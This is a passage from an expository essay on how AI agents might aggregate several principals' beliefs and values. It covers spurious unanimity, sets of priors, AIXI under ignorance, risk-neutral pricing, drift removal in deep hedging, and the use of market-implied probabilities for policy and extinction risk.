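Critch also describes a reading of the formula in which the agent appears to learn whose values are correct. The coin, which Critch calls a fiction, ties each principal's factual beliefs to that principal's goals, so a red cake counts as evidence that Alice's wishes ought to prevail. The color of a cake is evidence about who predicts colors well, but it seems irrelevant to who deserves the cake.

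### Spurious unanimity

A more basic objection is that agreement between people with incompatible beliefs may give an agent no reason to act. Mongin (2015) calls such agreement spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and thinks the bridge will end it, while the other treasures that way of life and thinks the bridge will leave it unharmed. Mongin argues that an outside organization should not fund the bridge on the basis of this agreement, because the two groups want it for opposite reasons.

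*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel between two gentlemen. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from the duel and prefers to fight. But under the true probability, whatever it is, their expected utilities add up to −4. The paper concludes that the two men's agreement cannot justify the duel, but not that society must forbid it.

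*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test for such cases. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it, and if they would all still prefer it under some single shared belief. One example that passes is a deal to fund a start-up that will either earn $10 million or lose $1 million. The founder thinks success is 90% likely but will not risk her own money. An investor who thinks it is 30% likely puts up the $1 million for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on 50%, because it moves the risk to someone willing to bear it.

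The cake bet fails the test because no single belief makes both Alice and Bob prefer it to sharing. If p is the probability that the cake is red, Alice expects 30p and Bob expects 30(1 − p). Sharing would give each of them 20, so Alice prefers the bet only if p is above 2/3, and Bob only if p is below 1/3. A designer could use this test to let a shared agent arrange insurance and investment between its principals but not pure bets. The test requires only the principals' utilities, so nobody gains by misreporting beliefs. It doesn't protect against the agent's own overconfidence, because it doesn't restrict which belief can justify a plan.

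Critch's policy respects every unanimous preference but has no single probability measure that applies to everyone's interests. Pooling people's beliefs provides a single measure but can override some unanimous preferences. Economists have shown that when people differ in both beliefs and utilities, an observer with one probability measure and one utility function that satisfy Savage's conditions generally cannot respect all their unanimous preferences without copying one person's beliefs or utilities. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) report that several economists trace this impossibility to spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require society to respect agreement only where people also agree on the probabilities. They prove that society's probabilities must then be a weighted combination of individuals' probabilities, and its utility a weighted combination of their utilities.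 With equal weights, the robot assigns a 50% probability to the cake being red and splits the cake, for a total utility of 40 instead of 30.

A designer can weight people's beliefs differently from their utilities, for example by giving more weight to the beliefs of people who predict well while counting everyone's interests equally. For an agent that serves the public or a family, this seems better than Critch's rule, because how much a person's welfare counts should not depend on how well they predict. Critch's rule suits parties such as firms, which can look after themselves and would otherwise refuse to share an agent.

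Averaging beliefs has its own problems. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn and see only their own. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, both people draw white, and an observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Each knows the number is even only if the other ball is also white, so each answers 10%, and the average is 10%. But only someone holding a white ball would give that answer, so the observer can infer that both balls are white and the number is certainly even. Averaging people's conclusions can thus give the opposite result to pooling their evidence. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related objection that the restricted rule of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler can force society to follow a shared preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information.

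Adding more forecasters to an average can also make it worse. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots scored only 0.26 points below them.

### Beliefs as a set of measures

Averaging beliefs of 5% and 15% gives a precise 10%, which may be a number nobody believes. The agent can instead keep a set of probability measures. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society's set contains only weighted averages of individuals' measures, so society is never uncertain about anything on which individuals agree. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) lets each person's beliefs be a set too. It also requires that, for every way of picking one measure from each person's set, society's set contain some weighted average of the measures picked. Suppose two people both say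 only that the probability of disaster is between 5% and 15%. Picking 5% from both means society's set must include 5%, and the same reasoning applies to 15%, so society cannot settle on 10%.

A set of probability measures may not determine which plan the agent should choose. The risky plan's mean ranges from 4.4 to 13 between the principal's probabilities and the agent's, and the safe plan's mean is 10, so which plan has the higher mean depends on the measure. The agent could ask its principal, follow a default, or judge each plan by the measure in the set that is least favorable to that plan.

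*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies sets of measures to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers a vast class of possible environments, each generated by a program, and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of the programs eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than one.

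Researchers have often read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to read it as the agent's ignorance. The agent's beliefs are then the set of all probability measures that give each event at least its stated probability. Wyeth and Hutter value a policy with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works even when probabilities do not add up to one. Here the integral equals the policy's lowest expected utility under any measure in the set.

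In one of their examples, the agent's choice depends on whether the missing probability means death or ignorance. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action that pays 1 and a perilous action that pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the payment. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, so always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the perilous action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation in its model. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so every payment that death would have prevented counts as 1. This adds 2/3, for a total of 4/3, so the agent chooses the perilous action.

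The two readings agree if rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, because dying is then as bad as the worst continuation. If rewards can be negative, an agent that values death at 0 may seek it out, as earlier work on AIXI found. Wyeth and Hutter add that reading the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. In the example, even the pessimistic agent takes a 50% risk of termination at every step, because its model contains no outcome worse than a reward of 1.

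## How market prices define a probability measure

An agent can take its probabilities from its own beliefs, from the beliefs of the people it serves, or from market prices. If nobody in a market can make a riskless profit, the prices are consistent with at least one set of positive weights, adding up to one, on the possible states. These weights form a risk-neutral measure, Q. Banks use Q to price options and other contracts whose payoffs depend on the price of something else. Q usually differs from the physical measure P, because a state's weight depends on how much people value money in that state as well as on how likely it is.

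### An option with two outcomes

Suppose the interest rate is zero and an asset costs 100. In a year it will be worth 120 with probability 0.7 or 90 with probability 0.3. Its mean value is 84 + 27 = 111, so buyers earn 11 on average for bearing the risk. To find Q, let q be the weight on a rise and require the weighted average to equal today's price:

120q + 90(1 − q) = 100, so q = 1/3.

An option to buy the asset for 100 in a year pays 20 after a rise and nothing after a fall. Its price under Q is 1/3 × 20 = 6.67, although its mean payoff under P is 0.7 × 20 = 14.

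A trader can confirm the lower figure without using any probabilities. The trader buys two thirds of the asset for 66.67, borrowing 60 and paying the other 6.67 with their own money. If the price rises, the holding is worth 80, and repaying the loan leaves 20. If the price falls, the holding is worth 60, and repaying the loan leaves nothing. These are exactly the option's payoffs, so the option must also cost 6.67. If someone offered 14 for it, the trader could sell the option, spend 6.67 on the copy and keep 7.33 without risk. Copying a payoff with other assets is called replication, and a riskless profit like this one is called an arbitrage.

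The option costs 6.67 and has a mean payoff of 14, so its expected return is 110%, compared with 11% for the asset. The return is higher because the option's buyer in effect holds 66.67 of the asset with only 6.67 of their own money. This multiplies both the expected return and the risk by ten, so a 10% fall in the asset wipes out the buyer's stake.

The option's price does not depend on the probability of 0.7 once we know the asset's price. If everyone lowered that probability to 0.6 and the asset still cost 100, the option would still cost 6.67.

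### State prices and the value of money

A state price is the price today of one unit of money paid only if a given state occurs. Here the state prices are 1/3 for a rise and 2/3 for a fall. To find the price of any payoff, we multiply the amount it pays in each state by that state's price and add the results. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (Chen and Kay, 2026) traces the idea of state prices to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu. State prices add up to today's price of a sure unit next year. When the interest rate is not zero, that total is not 1, so we divide each state price by it to get the weights in Q. At an interest rate of 5%, for example, both state prices would be 0.476 and both weights 0.5.

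| | Rise | Fall | Mean under P | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | 120 | 90 | 111 | 100 |
| Option | 20 | 0 | 14 | 6.67 |
| Insurance against a fall | 0 | 10 | 3 | 6.67 |
| Physical measure P | 0.70 | 0.30 | | |
| Risk-neutral measure Q | 0.33 | 0.67 | | |
| Stochastic discount factor | 0.48 | 2.22 | | |

To see why the market weight on a fall is more than twice its probability, consider an investor who can buy money in either state. One more unit in state s raises the investor's expected utility by P(s) · u′(c(s)). Here c(s) is the amount the investor has in that state, and u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more money. If a dollar bought more expected utility in one state than in another, the investor would move money there. The investor stops when a dollar buys the same amount everywhere, which makes state prices proportional to P(s) · u′(c(s)). Dividing by the total gives

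Q(s) = P(s) · u′(c(s)) / Σ P(t) · u′(c(t)),

where the sum runs over all states t. In the example, an extra unit of money must be worth 4.67 times as much after a fall as after a rise.

The stochastic discount factor, m, is the state price divided by the physical probability. Multiplying each payoff by m and averaging under P gives its price:

Price = E_P[m · X].

With zero interest, m is the density of Q with respect to P, so m can be treated as part of either the probability or the value. The same ambiguity prevents an observer from inferring beliefs from choices.

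The insurance in the table costs as much as the option, although its mean payoff is 3 and the option's is 14. Buyers of the insurance lose 3.67 on average and accept this because it pays when money is worth most to them. The asset pays more when money is worth less to investors, so they hold it only if they gain on average.

Q is called "risk-neutral" because the mean payoff of every traded asset under Q equals its price, as it would if everybody believed Q and nobody minded risk. The people in this market may still all dislike risk. The weights in Q already include their risk aversion, so someone who prices a contract with Q should not deduct an extra amount for risk.

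The weights also depend on the unit of account, as Chen and Kay emphasize. That is why the bettor with dollars and yen had two sets of fair odds. If traders measure value in units of the asset instead of money, the weights become 1/3 × 1.2 = 0.4 and 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. The option is worth a sixth of the asset after a rise, so its price is 0.4 × 1/6 = 1/15 of the asset, which is again 6.67 in money.

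In a real market, analysts can estimate Q from the prices of options to buy the same asset at different fixed prices. Suppose an index can take only whole-number values, and an investor buys one option to purchase it at 99 and one at 101, and sells two at 100. The investor receives 1 if the index ends at 100 and nothing otherwise, so the cost of this package is the state price of 100. According to Chen and Kay, measures obtained from option prices often give more weight to large falls than physical estimates do, partly because investors pay extra for protection against crashes.

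### When the weights exist and when they are unique

The first fundamental theorem of asset pricing states that a market has no arbitrage exactly when there is a risk-neutral measure Q that assigns positive probability to the same events as P. Under Q, every asset's discounted price is a martingale, which means that its expected future value equals its present value. Suppose the asset costing 100 could only become 120 or 105. For its expected value to be 100, the probability of 120 would have to be −1/3, so no risk-neutral measure exists, and anyone could borrow 100, buy the asset and gain at least 5. With continuous trading, the theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than the absence of arbitrage.

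The second fundamental theorem is that an arbitrage-free market has only one risk-neutral measure exactly when it is complete, meaning that traders can replicate every payoff. The market with two outcomes is complete. So is the model that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton used in 1973 to price options, in which an asset's price moves continuously with a steady average growth rate, or drift, and random fluctuations around it. Girsanov's theorem describes what a change of measure does in such a model. Moving from P to Q changes the drift but leaves the volatility, the size of the fluctuations, as it was:

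dS/S = μ dt + σ dW_P = r dt + σ dW_Q, where dW_Q = dW_P + ((μ − r)/σ) dt.

Here S is the asset's price, μ its drift under P, r the interest rate and σ the volatility. W_P and W_Q are random fluctuations that average zero under P and Q respectively. If μ is 8%, r is 3% and σ is 20%, the probability that the price falls by at least 30% in a year is about 1.9% under P and 3.3% under Q.

Most real markets are incomplete because prices jump, volatility changes unpredictably, and trading costs money. Suppose the asset costing 100 can also stay at 100, and the physical probabilities of a rise, no change and a fall are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The price of 100 now requires only that the weight on a fall be twice the weight on a rise. The weight on a rise can be anything between 0 and 1/3, so the option can have any price between 0 and 6.67 without creating an arbitrage. Holding two thirds of the asset and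 borrowing 60 no longer replicates the option, because that portfolio is worth 6.67 if the price doesn't move, while the option pays nothing.

One choice among the possible measures is the minimal-entropy measure, the one closest to P in relative entropy. Relative entropy is Σ Q(s) · log(Q(s)/P(s)), which is zero when the two measures are the same and grows as they differ more. If x(s) is the gain on the asset in state s, the minimal-entropy measure Q is found by multiplying each P(s) by e^(−θx(s)) and rescaling so the results sum to one. θ is set so that the mean gain under Q is zero, which makes it about 0.054 here. Another choice is the variance-optimal measure, which comes from minimizing the average squared error of a hedge.

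| | Rise to 120 | Stays at 100 | Fall to 90 | Mean payoff of option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measure | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Minimal-entropy measure | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 4.21 |
| Variance-optimal measure | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 3.85 |

Both measures fit the asset's price, so the market data gives no reason to prefer one option price over the other. *Model Risk Analysis for Entropic Hedging Strategies* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Marco Frittelli linked the minimal-entropy measure to exponential utility. The measure's weights are those of an investor with exponential utility who has already traded as much of the asset as they want, so anyone who uses it adopts a particular attitude to risk.

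Learning the density from data still involves choosing among measures. *Neural Networks Learning the Radon–Nikodym Derivative* (2026) trains a network to learn the density without specifying entropy or variance as the criterion, but notes that the network's size and training constraints favor some measures over others.

### A hedging agent that learns to bet

The choice between P and Q matters in practice for an agent that learns to trade. A bank that has sold an option usually hedges by trading other assets to offset changes in what it owes. In deep hedging, which Hans Buehler and colleagues introduced in 2019, a neural network learns to do this on simulated price paths. It chooses trades at each step and is trained to improve a risk-adjusted measure of the final profit or loss. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) argues that the method counts as reinforcement learning even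 though feedback comes only at the end of each path.

A realistic simulator reproduces the average growth of past prices. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Hedging* that the S&P 500 had risen over the previous ten years, so a learner would learn to own stocks and sell insurance against falls. An agent trained on such simulated prices learns both to hedge and to bet that prices will keep rising.

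The option with two outcomes shows how large the bet can be. Suppose the agent has sold the option for 6.67 and has exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−λx), with λ = 0.05. This utility has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so the agent's attitude to a gamble does not depend on its existing wealth. Holding two thirds of a unit of the asset hedges the option perfectly and guarantees a final profit of zero. But if the agent uses the physical probabilities, its best holding is 1.69 units. The extra 1.03 units are the same amount it would buy if it had never sold the option. The agent gains 20.5 if the asset rises and loses 10.3 if it falls, so a bank that wanted only a hedge is now exposed to a fall in the asset's price.

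Buehler and colleagues show that this split holds generally for exponential utility when there are no trading costs. The best strategy under P is the sum of the best hedge under the minimal-entropy measure and the best strategy under P for someone with nothing to hedge.

The bet depends on the drift, which is hard to estimate. If volatility is 20% a year, 25 years of data leave a standard error of about 4 percentage points on the average annual return. In the earlier example, the asset's average return exceeded the interest rate by only 5 points.

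### Removing the drift

Buehler and colleagues remove the drift by reweighting the simulated paths without changing the paths themselves. They first train an agent that has nothing to hedge, so that it finds the most attractive bet. They then multiply each path's weight by the agent's marginal utility on that path, which gives less weight to paths where the bet wins and more to paths where it loses. Finally, they train the hedging agent on the reweighted paths.

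In the example, the most attractive bet is 1.03 units of the asset, which gains 20.5 after a rise and loses 10.3 after a fall. With exponential utility, marginal utility is proportional to e^(−λx), which is 0.36 after the gain and 1.67 after the loss. Multiplying by the physical probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.25 and 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.50. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 1/3 and 2/3, the same weights we found from the asset's price.

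The method works because of a property of the best bet. If G is the gain from that bet, a slightly larger or smaller holding leaves expected utility unchanged, so

E_P[u′(G) · ΔS] = 0,

where ΔS is the change in the asset's price. Once we rescale u′(G) to average one, it is a density, and the equation means that the average price change under the new measure is zero. The argument does not depend on how the simulator works. It does require a market without arbitrage, since otherwise the agent would keep enlarging its bet forever.

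When trading has costs, some drift can remain. Buehler and colleagues prove that no strategy makes money on average if each asset's expected payoff lies between the prices at which a trader can sell and buy a small amount of it.

They first tested the method on a statistical model of the EURO STOXX 50 (a European stock index) and options on it. The model generated 100,000 paths of 30 days each. After reweighting, the average gain on each option was smaller than the cost of trading it, even on paths that the researchers had not used to compute the weights. A new agent trained to find profitable bets under the new measure made gains that clustered tightly around zero. This second check was fairly lenient because the agent paid twice the trading costs, which made profitable bets harder to find.

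The next test used a neural network to simulate the market. One agent trained on the original paths and another on the reweighted ones. Each hedged a digital option, which pays a fixed amount if the price ends above a set level. In tests on the original paths, the agent trained on reweighted paths had fewer extreme results. Subtracting the pure bet from the other agent's trades made the two agents' distributions of results nearly the same, as the theory predicts.

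The researchers then reweighted the test paths to hurt the first agent, up to a relative entropy of 0.05 or 0.5 from the original measure. In the two-outcome market, those distances correspond to lowering the probability of a rise from 70% to about 55% or 22%. The first agent's results became much worse even at the smaller distance, while the second agent's hardly changed. This is good evidence that the method protects a hedge from errors in estimated drift, but weaker evidence that it protects against other kinds of error, because the researchers chose changes that would hurt an agent relying on drift.

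Removing the drift also gives up whatever the bet would have earned. This is clearly right for an agent whose only job is to hedge, but it doesn't settle whether other agents should base decisions on market weights.

### Other ways to stop the betting

A more cautious objective can also discourage betting. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained agents on simulated S&P 500 prices to minimize the average of their worst losses. They compared each agent with delta hedging, the standard method, which sets the holding by how much the option's price moves with the asset's price. When the objective covered the worst 15% of outcomes or fewer, the agents' holdings were close to those of delta hedging, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. When it covered the worst half or more, the correlation was about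 −0.27. These agents' extra trades earned an average of about 1.37 on an option that cost 3.16, but risked very large losses.

François and colleagues suggest that removing the drift might not prevent such speculation, because some of the extra trades don't meet their definition of statistical arbitrage, which requires a trade to be better than doing nothing under the agent's risk measure. Buehler and colleagues define it more broadly, as any trade with a positive average gain, so their method should remove these trades too.

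*Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* (2026) takes another approach, rewarding an agent for how closely its final wealth matches the option's payoff. Agents trained under P also don't always speculate. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) tested its agents' learned strategies for statistical arbitrage and found none.

### Later risk-neutral simulators

Reweighting becomes harder with longer paths and more assets. A path's weight is in effect a product of daily weights, so a few paths can end up with most of the total weight. *Risk-Neutral Market Simulation* (Wiese and Murray, 2022) computes the weights one day at a time and uses them to train a second simulator, which generates paths directly from the risk-neutral measure.

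By August 2026, Buehler himself had serious reservations about reweighting. In *DYSANOS*, Buehler, Horvath and colleagues (2026) reweighted 100,000 simulated paths and removed the drift from 48 options and the underlying index. But this took repeated attempts, and they call the procedure "brittle" and unsuitable for production use.

In *GROMM*, Wiese, Buehler and Horvath (October 2026) replaced reweighting with an explicit formula. The designer specifies how random shocks move the market, and the formula gives the drift that makes the expected change in every option's price zero. This leaves the model less freedom to match historical price movements. The researchers fitted the model to S&P 500 options from January 2022 to August 2025, and more than 95% of its initial prices fell between the market's buying and selling prices. The expected price change was numerically zero for all 5,001 instruments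 they tested, compared with 49 per date in the earlier work. These tests show that the simulator is risk-neutral, but they do not measure how well agents trained on it hedge.

A risk-neutral simulator can still have the wrong volatility, or describe a market that has since changed. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving extra weight to the paths on which the agent currently loses most, and by altering the paths to make them harder to hedge. The weights depend on the agent's losses, not on market prices. In a simulated market whose average growth and volatility shifted over time, the method reduced the average of the worst losses in the most distant test period by 19%, from 8.99 to 7.27. On simulators fitted to the prices of five stocks, it lowered risk relative to ordinary training in six of ten comparisons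 and matched ordinary training in three.

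## Whether an agent should act on market weights

Market weights suit a bank's hedging agent, whose job is to offset a debt rather than to bet. In *Optimal Outlooks*, Kocherlakota (2012), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, proposed a much wider use for them. He argued that public officials should base decisions on risk-neutral probabilities even if they have good statistical forecasts. If he is right, the same might hold for an AI agent that acts for many people.

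### Kocherlakota's argument

A policymaker acts today, but the costs and benefits arrive later, in a state that nobody yet knows. Money is worth more in some states, such as a deep recession, than in others. Market prices reflect these relative values, because people pay more for money in the states where they need it most. Kocherlakota concludes that the policymaker should weight future benefits by risk-neutral probabilities, which, unlike statistical probabilities, include these relative values.

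In the two-outcome market described earlier, an asset rises with probability 0.7 and falls with probability 0.3, and the market weights are 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose a public project would earn 6 after a rise and lose 8 after a fall. Its mean payoff is 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8 under P and 2 − 5.33 = −3.33 under Q. Kocherlakota's policymaker rejects the project because it would take money from people when they are short of it.

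Another version of the speech, the Minneapolis Fed's *Optimal Outlooks*, applies the argument to a central bank with an inflation target. Suppose the target is 2%, and a shock will push inflation up or down by one percentage point with equal probability. If people are worse off when inflation is high, the market weight on the upward shock might be 0.6. The average shock under market weights is then +0.2 percentage points, so the bank should aim for 1.8%, even though its forecasters will then expect inflation to fall short of the target.

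Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2016) proved a formal version of this argument in *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers*. In their model, identical households trade claims on every state, and then a policymaker chooses an action. If markets are complete and the action's benefits are equivalent to consumption, maximizing the market-weighted benefit leads to the same action as maximizing the households' own utility, whereas maximizing the statistical mean usually does not. They compare using market weights to using interest rates, which officials already do when they weigh next year's money against this year's.

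The economists Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford had warned that risk premiums distort market forecasts of inflation. Feldman and colleagues reply that policymakers need the premium because it measures how much households dislike losses in each state. That is a good reply if the policymaker wants to make a decision, but someone who only wants to know how likely high inflation is still has to remove the premium.

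### One set of weights for many people

The people an AI agent serves are not identical, but if markets were complete, everyone who could trade freely would value a little more money in each state at its market price. For example, two people who give a recession probabilities of 10% and 30% would hold different portfolios but put the same value on a small extra payoff. The agent would therefore not have to decide whose beliefs to use when evaluating small monetary effects.

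The case for acting on market weights fails for people who cannot trade. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe asset prices as roughly a wealth-weighted average across investors. A worker with no savings therefore has almost no influence on the weights, even if that worker suffers most in a state that investors hardly mind.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by half. The owners of private AI firms gain so much that ordinary households consume a quarter less. Under the model's assumed risk aversion, an extra dollar is then worth 0.75⁻⁴ ≈ 3.2 times as much to those households as before. They cannot buy shares in the private firms, so they buy listed AI stocks as partial insurance. If the chance of such an advance is 1% per period, these stocks cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends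 as other stocks. The private owners would be richer after the advance and would therefore put much less weight on that state, so an agent serving both groups could not represent them with one set of weights.

Prices also reflect factors unrelated to the value of money in different states. Bauer and Rudebusch (2015), in *Optimal policy and market-based expectations*, advise policymakers to be cautious because changes in risk and liquidity premiums both move prices. Kocherlakota's argument implies that the weights should include the risk premium but not the liquidity premium. Investors may pay extra for a bond because it is easy to sell, and an agent that sees only the price has to estimate that extra amount in order to remove it. Prices may also become less informative as AI agents do more of the trading, according to Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World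 in Finance*.

### Large actions and benefits other than money

A market price measures the value of a little more money. *On the Use of Market-Based Probabilities for Policy Decisions* (Armenter, 2015) shows how this can mislead a policymaker whose action is large. In its example, a town earns 5 if the sun shines but only 1 if it rains, because of flooding, and the probability of rain is 5%. A dam would add 9.5 to the town's income if it rains, by preventing floods and watering valuable crops, and would cost 0.5 if the sun shines.

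If utility is the logarithm of income, the dam raises expected utility by 0.05 × log(10.5/1) + 0.95 × log(4.5/5) ≈ 0.017, so the town should build it. But the market weights depend on whether people expect the dam to be built.

| What people expect | Market weight on rain | Market-weighted benefit of dam | Policymaker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dam | 21% | 1.58 | Build |
| Dam | 2% | −0.28 | Do not build |

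If people expect the dam to be built, they also expect to be rich when it rains, so they pay little for money that they would receive only if it rains. The policymaker wrongly concludes that they do not value the dam and does not build it. If people expect no dam, the policymaker builds one.

Prices can also contain too little information. Suppose two equally likely states bring incomes of 40 and 60, and the policymaker can move money between the states. The best policy moves 10, leaving people with 50 in each. If people expect that policy, both market weights are 1/2 and every transfer has a market-weighted benefit of zero, so the policymaker would have to know the incomes to find the right amount. Feldman and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that each further unit of the action brings a smaller benefit.

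Market weights can also lead an agent to the wrong choice when the benefits are not money. Suppose one safety programme prevents ten injuries if the asset in the earlier market rises, and another prevents ten if it falls. On average, the programmes prevent 7 and 3 injuries. Under market weights the figures are 3.3 and 6.7, so an agent that counted injuries with those weights would choose the worse programme. The error arises because money is worth 4.67 times as much after a fall, while an injury is equally bad in either state.

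The agent could first convert injuries into money. People who are short of money will pay less to avoid an injury, so if avoiding one is worth 1 after a fall, it is worth 4.67 after a rise. The programmes are then worth 15.6 and 6.7, in the original ratio of 7 to 3. The conversion cancels the market's adjustment and returns the agent to the physical probabilities. Armenter shows that for large benefits even this conversion fails, unless the agent measures every benefit relative to the best policy, the very policy it is trying to find. He still thinks market prices are useful evidence in most cases, and suggests that a policymaker use them to update prior beliefs.

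### Payoffs without a market price

A firm's profit is the market value of its output minus the cost of its inputs. When the output arrives in the future and markets are incomplete, it may have no agreed market value. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025) surveys fifty years of work on this problem. Shareholders agree on the value of any payoff they could reproduce with traded assets, but can disagree on the value of any other.

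In the earlier market, an asset costing 100 can rise to 120, stay at 100 or fall to 90. One shareholder's weights on these outcomes are 0.21, 0.37 and 0.42, and another's are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. Both sets of weights give the asset a price of 100. A plan that costs 5 and pays 10 only if the price stays the same is worth 3.7 to the first shareholder and 7 to the second, so they disagree about whether it makes a profit.

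Some criteria in the survey allow side payments. If each of the two shareholders owns half the firm, the plan costs one of them 0.65 and gives the other 1, so a payment of 0.80 from the second to the first would leave both better off. To arrange this, an AI agent would have to know each person's own weights, which it cannot get from market prices.

### When the agent changes the probabilities

Kocherlakota's policymaker changes how much people gain or lose in each state, but not how likely the states are. Many safety decisions do change those probabilities. In *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (2015), Magill, Quinzii and Rochet study a large firm that can spend money to make a bad outcome less likely. In that outcome the firm produces less, so customers pay higher prices and workers earn lower wages.

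Suppose that spending 5 would cut the probability of an accident from 20% to 10%, and that an accident would cost shareholders 30 and workers and customers a combined 40. The spending would reduce shareholders' expected loss by 3 and the total expected loss by 7. A firm that maximizes shareholder value would therefore not spend the 5, although the total benefit exceeds the cost. Magill and colleagues propose that such a firm should instead maximize the combined benefit to shareholders, workers and customers. In their model, this gives the best result if there is only one firm and the people in each group are alike. If several firms compete, each spends too much on avoiding its own failure because it ignores how that failure would benefit its rivals' workers and customers.

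Feldman and colleagues point out that one can redefine the states so that the action no longer changes their probabilities. For example, "an accident happens" could become "the machine has a crack that an inspection would find", which is equally likely whether or not anyone inspects. This works mathematically, but the market would then have to price claims on hidden cracks. An agent deciding how much to spend to prevent an unprecedented accident will rarely find such a price.

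### States in which nobody can spend the money

A contract that pays $1 million if humanity goes extinct next year is worth nothing to a buyer who cares about having the money, however likely extinction is, because nobody could collect the payment. Reselling it doesn't help, since every later buyer has the same problem. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that the stochastic discount factor would be zero if humanity went extinct. It could also be zero if AI made everyone so rich that more money was worthless.

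Suppose the earlier two-outcome market also has a 10% chance of extinction, and everything else stays in proportion. The rise and the fall now have probabilities of 0.63 and 0.27, and every future payment loses a tenth of its value. The price of a bond that pays 1 drops from 1 to 0.90, and the price of the option drops from 6.67 to 6.00. The ratio of the option's price to the bond's is still 6.67, and the risk-neutral weights are still 1/3 and 2/3. Andrews and Farboodi show that, in general, the ratio of the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the states in which money has value.

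An objective built on these weights therefore gives extinction no weight, although it can be extremely sensitive to disasters that leave survivors. If everyone has logarithmic utility, a 1% chance that everybody's consumption falls to a hundredth of its normal level gets a market weight of about 50%. Extinction can't be treated as zero consumption in the formula for marginal utility, because money would then be infinitely valuable. Chen remarks in his preface that it is cleaner to treat consumption after extinction as undefined.

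One could try to estimate the chance of extinction from the prices of smaller disasters. The economist Robin Hanson did this in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, on Overcoming Bias, by extending a model that Pindyck and Wang fitted to market data. The model implied a 57% chance that a sudden shock would destroy at least 15% of capital within fifty years, but only a 1.6 in 100,000 chance that one would destroy more than half within two centuries. Hanson accepted that markets would not price extinction itself, but asked how likely it could be if such large losses were so improbable. He also noted that the largest disasters may not follow the same pattern as small ones, which weakens the inference.

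### Interest rates as a signal of extinction

The bond in the example fell to 0.90, which means that the interest rate rose from zero to 11%. Chow and colleagues argued in an online post, and again in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that markets would reveal an expected extinction in this way. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer more. In the simplest model, the interest rate after inflation is

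r = ρ + σg,

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including their chance of dying, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. A 10% yearly chance of extinction would add about ten points to ρ. Very fast growth would also raise the rate. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises r from 3% to 31%. The American 30-year rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect AI to transform the world within decades or the market was badly wrong.

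One objection is that an investor who foresees extinction cannot profit from it. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the post, imagines a machine that pays $100 the day after AI transforms the world. By then its owner will be dead or too rich for $100 to matter. The last buyer would therefore pay nothing for it, and earlier buyers, unable to resell it, would pay nothing either. Well-informed investors can spend more of their own money, but the reply estimates that tens of millions of people would have to save less before interest rates moved. The rate would then reflect the opinions of prosperous savers more than the best information. One commenter answered that people who expected rapid progress in AI had already made a lot of money from AI stocks. That is a good answer for futures in which property still matters, but not for extinction.

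The direct evidence is also thin. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors may instead lower interest rates, because people save more to protect themselves.

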